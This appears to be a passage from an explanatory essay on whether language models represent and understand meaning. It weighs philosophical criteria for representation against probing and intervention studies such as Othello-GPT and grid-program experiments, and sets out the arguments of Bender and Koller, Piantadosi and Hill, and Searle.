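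One of Coelho Mollo and Millière's thought experiments shows that measuring the finished model could never be enough. Suppose an untrained model starts out, by coincidence, with exactly the same weights as a trained one. The two models produce the same activations for every text, so every cosine, probe and intervention gives the same result. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained model's states refer to anything, because only those states have a history of selection. Someone who thinks understanding is a matter of structure could treat the same example as a reason to reject the second condition.

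### When an activation counts as a representation

Even the word "representation" needs a standard. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
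- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, in principle, represent the property wrongly.

Harding's first two criteria correspond to probes and interventions, and Sakata and colleagues used both in their study of hierarchies. They tested use by subtracting the direction for places in France from the activation for "Paris", adding the one for places in Germany, and checking whether "Germany" became more likely than "France" as the continuation of "Paris is part of". For organisms, their method read the right parent from Llama 3.2 3B 90% of the time, and the intervention worked 65% of the time. In Qwen3 14B, the figures were 80% and 12%. The evidence for representation by Harding's criteria is therefore much weaker in Qwen3 14B, although a different intervention might have worked better.

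Some philosophical theories hold that carrying information about something is enough for mental representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if this is right, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But smoke carries information about fire and cannot misrepresent it, so many philosophers also require the possibility of error.

Errors in a model's representations are difficult to measure. In one of Sakata and colleagues' examples from Llama 3.1 8B, the method correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but then put it under fish. Either the model's activation misrepresented dolphins, or the method misread an accurate activation. The second seems more likely, because the team had kept only examples that the model answered correctly in a quiz. To show misrepresentation, researchers would need to find that when the model answers incorrectly,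 the activation contains the matching wrong value, and that correcting the value corrects the answer.

Even that would not settle whether the activation was wrong. Suppose a model has learned from a website where most people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. An activation that leads the model to write "Sydney" gives the wrong capital but correctly predicts the website's text. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the activation's function is to track facts about Australia or to track the text. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises this objection to accounts based on information, arguing that a model that predicts the next token well makes no error by the standard of its own task.

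Others would drop the third criterion, the possibility of misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that this possibility explains nothing by itself and isn't needed to identify a representation. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes such findings less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) keeps criteria close to the other two, information and use, but considers misrepresentation redundant for its purposes.

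### A board that the model never saw

Games are useful for testing these ideas because there is a definite fact about what the text describes. Othello-GPT, the model mentioned earlier, was a small transformer that Li and others (2023) trained on Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and nothing in the data described the board or the rules. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that nonlinear probes for the contents of each square had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained model and 26.2% on a copy with random weights.

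The baseline matters because the moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position from a record of the moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) therefore stresses that the map from activations to the world should be simple. Nanda and others (2023) used a simple map, the linear probes for "mine" and "yours". They also flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even though the list of moves stayed the same.

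In Harding's terms, this is good evidence for information and use. It is also some evidence for misrepresentation, because after the flip the activations represent a board that the moves could not have produced, and the model's predictions fit that wrong board.

Yuan and Søgaard later extended these results to seven models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found some limits. When trained on the full set of artificial games, every model proposed an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When a model had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. It would have stayed below 0.2% if each move had the same small chance of error. The single-move test therefore overstates how robustly the models command the game. Prior training on ordinary language often made the results worse.

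Yuan and Søgaard also found that the models' representations map closely onto each other, in some cases with 99% accuracy and without any paired examples. They see this as stronger evidence for an internal board than probes provide, and as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. The agreement suggests that the structure is not an artefact of a probe, but it doesn't show that the models' vectors refer to a board rather than to regularities in the move lists, because all the models learned from the same kinds of lists.

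According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers still debate whether models learn world representations or surface statistics. The study trains models on several versions of Othello in which the same moves lead to different boards, so to determine the position, a model must track which rules apply as well as the moves. It defines "world model" modestly, as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. Othello-GPT's activations fit this definition well, but the definition does not cover understanding.

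### Programs and what they do

Computer programs come closer to language, because a program has a form, its code, and a meaning in a strict sense, what it does when it runs. In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on Java code, and never shown inputs and outputs, could not be expected to run a program.

Jin and Rinard (2024) tested a similar case by training a transformer on artificial programs that move a robot around a grid. Probes could read the robot's intermediate states from the model's activations, although the training text never contained these states. The readings became more accurate as training went on.

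A probe might have learned to run the programs itself, from activations that recorded only the commands. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands and trained new probes to read the states that the same programs would produce under the new meanings. If the activations contained only the code, the new probes should have done about as well as the old ones. They did worse, which suggests that the model had already partly interpreted the code under the original meanings. Random labels could not have tested this, because the control task needs to be about as complicated as the real one, as the altered task is.

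The experiment doesn't quite refute Bender and Koller. Each program in the training data followed examples showing the grid before and after it ran, and their thought experiment excludes this kind of evidence. They had considered the similar objection that real Java code contains tests with inputs and expected outputs, and replied that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. Both this study and the original Othello work used small models in artificial worlds. The same method is much harder to apply to ordinary language because nobody can list the true state of the world behind each sentence.

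### Structure, world and experience

Suppose a future study found that a language model's activations contained a detailed, accurate description of the situation in a story, and that changing this description changed everything the model wrote to match. Piantadosi and Hill would count this as strong evidence of meaning. Bender and Koller could accept every result and still say that the model had learned a very good reflection of meaning. They disagree about whether "understanding" means a structural and causal property, which these methods can measure, or a relation to the world or an experience, which they can't.

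The structural view's best reply is that strictly requiring contact with things would exclude much of what people understand. Few people could pick out enriched uranium, and many who use f = m·a without difficulty could not say what "mass" ultimately refers to. The Othello result also shows that learning from form can go beyond surface patterns, since keeping track of the board was a good way to predict the text.

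Sceptics can reply that Othello is a special case, because its rules determine which moves are legal and no such rules determine what people write. Training has also affected ordinary models' answers in tasks where only one answer is correct. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 (2023) counted the letters in a list. The model was right 97% of the time when there were 30 letters and 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because 30 is the more common number in text. Newer models may not make this mistake. People also let irrelevant content affect their judgement of whether an argument is valid, so one such failure can't show that a system has no understanding at all.

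A different objection, made in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, is that the same words can express different things on different occasions, only the speaker's intentions decide which, and language models have no intentions. Piantadosi and Hill answer that models have rich internal states that cause what they write. The "rabbit" features that shaped Claude's rhyming line are a good example. Whether such states are intentions depends on whether intending requires more, such as wanting something.

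If understanding requires experience, none of these measurements can detect it. In Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules, and many people feel that nothing in the room understands Chinese. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that understanding language doesn't require consciousness, but this is also a philosophical claim, which measuring activations can't confirm or refute.

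Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states might have content that doesn't match human concepts, because training selected those states for different purposes. A probe trained on a human label would then find the direction closest to that label, and it could score well while still describing the model's concept incorrectly.
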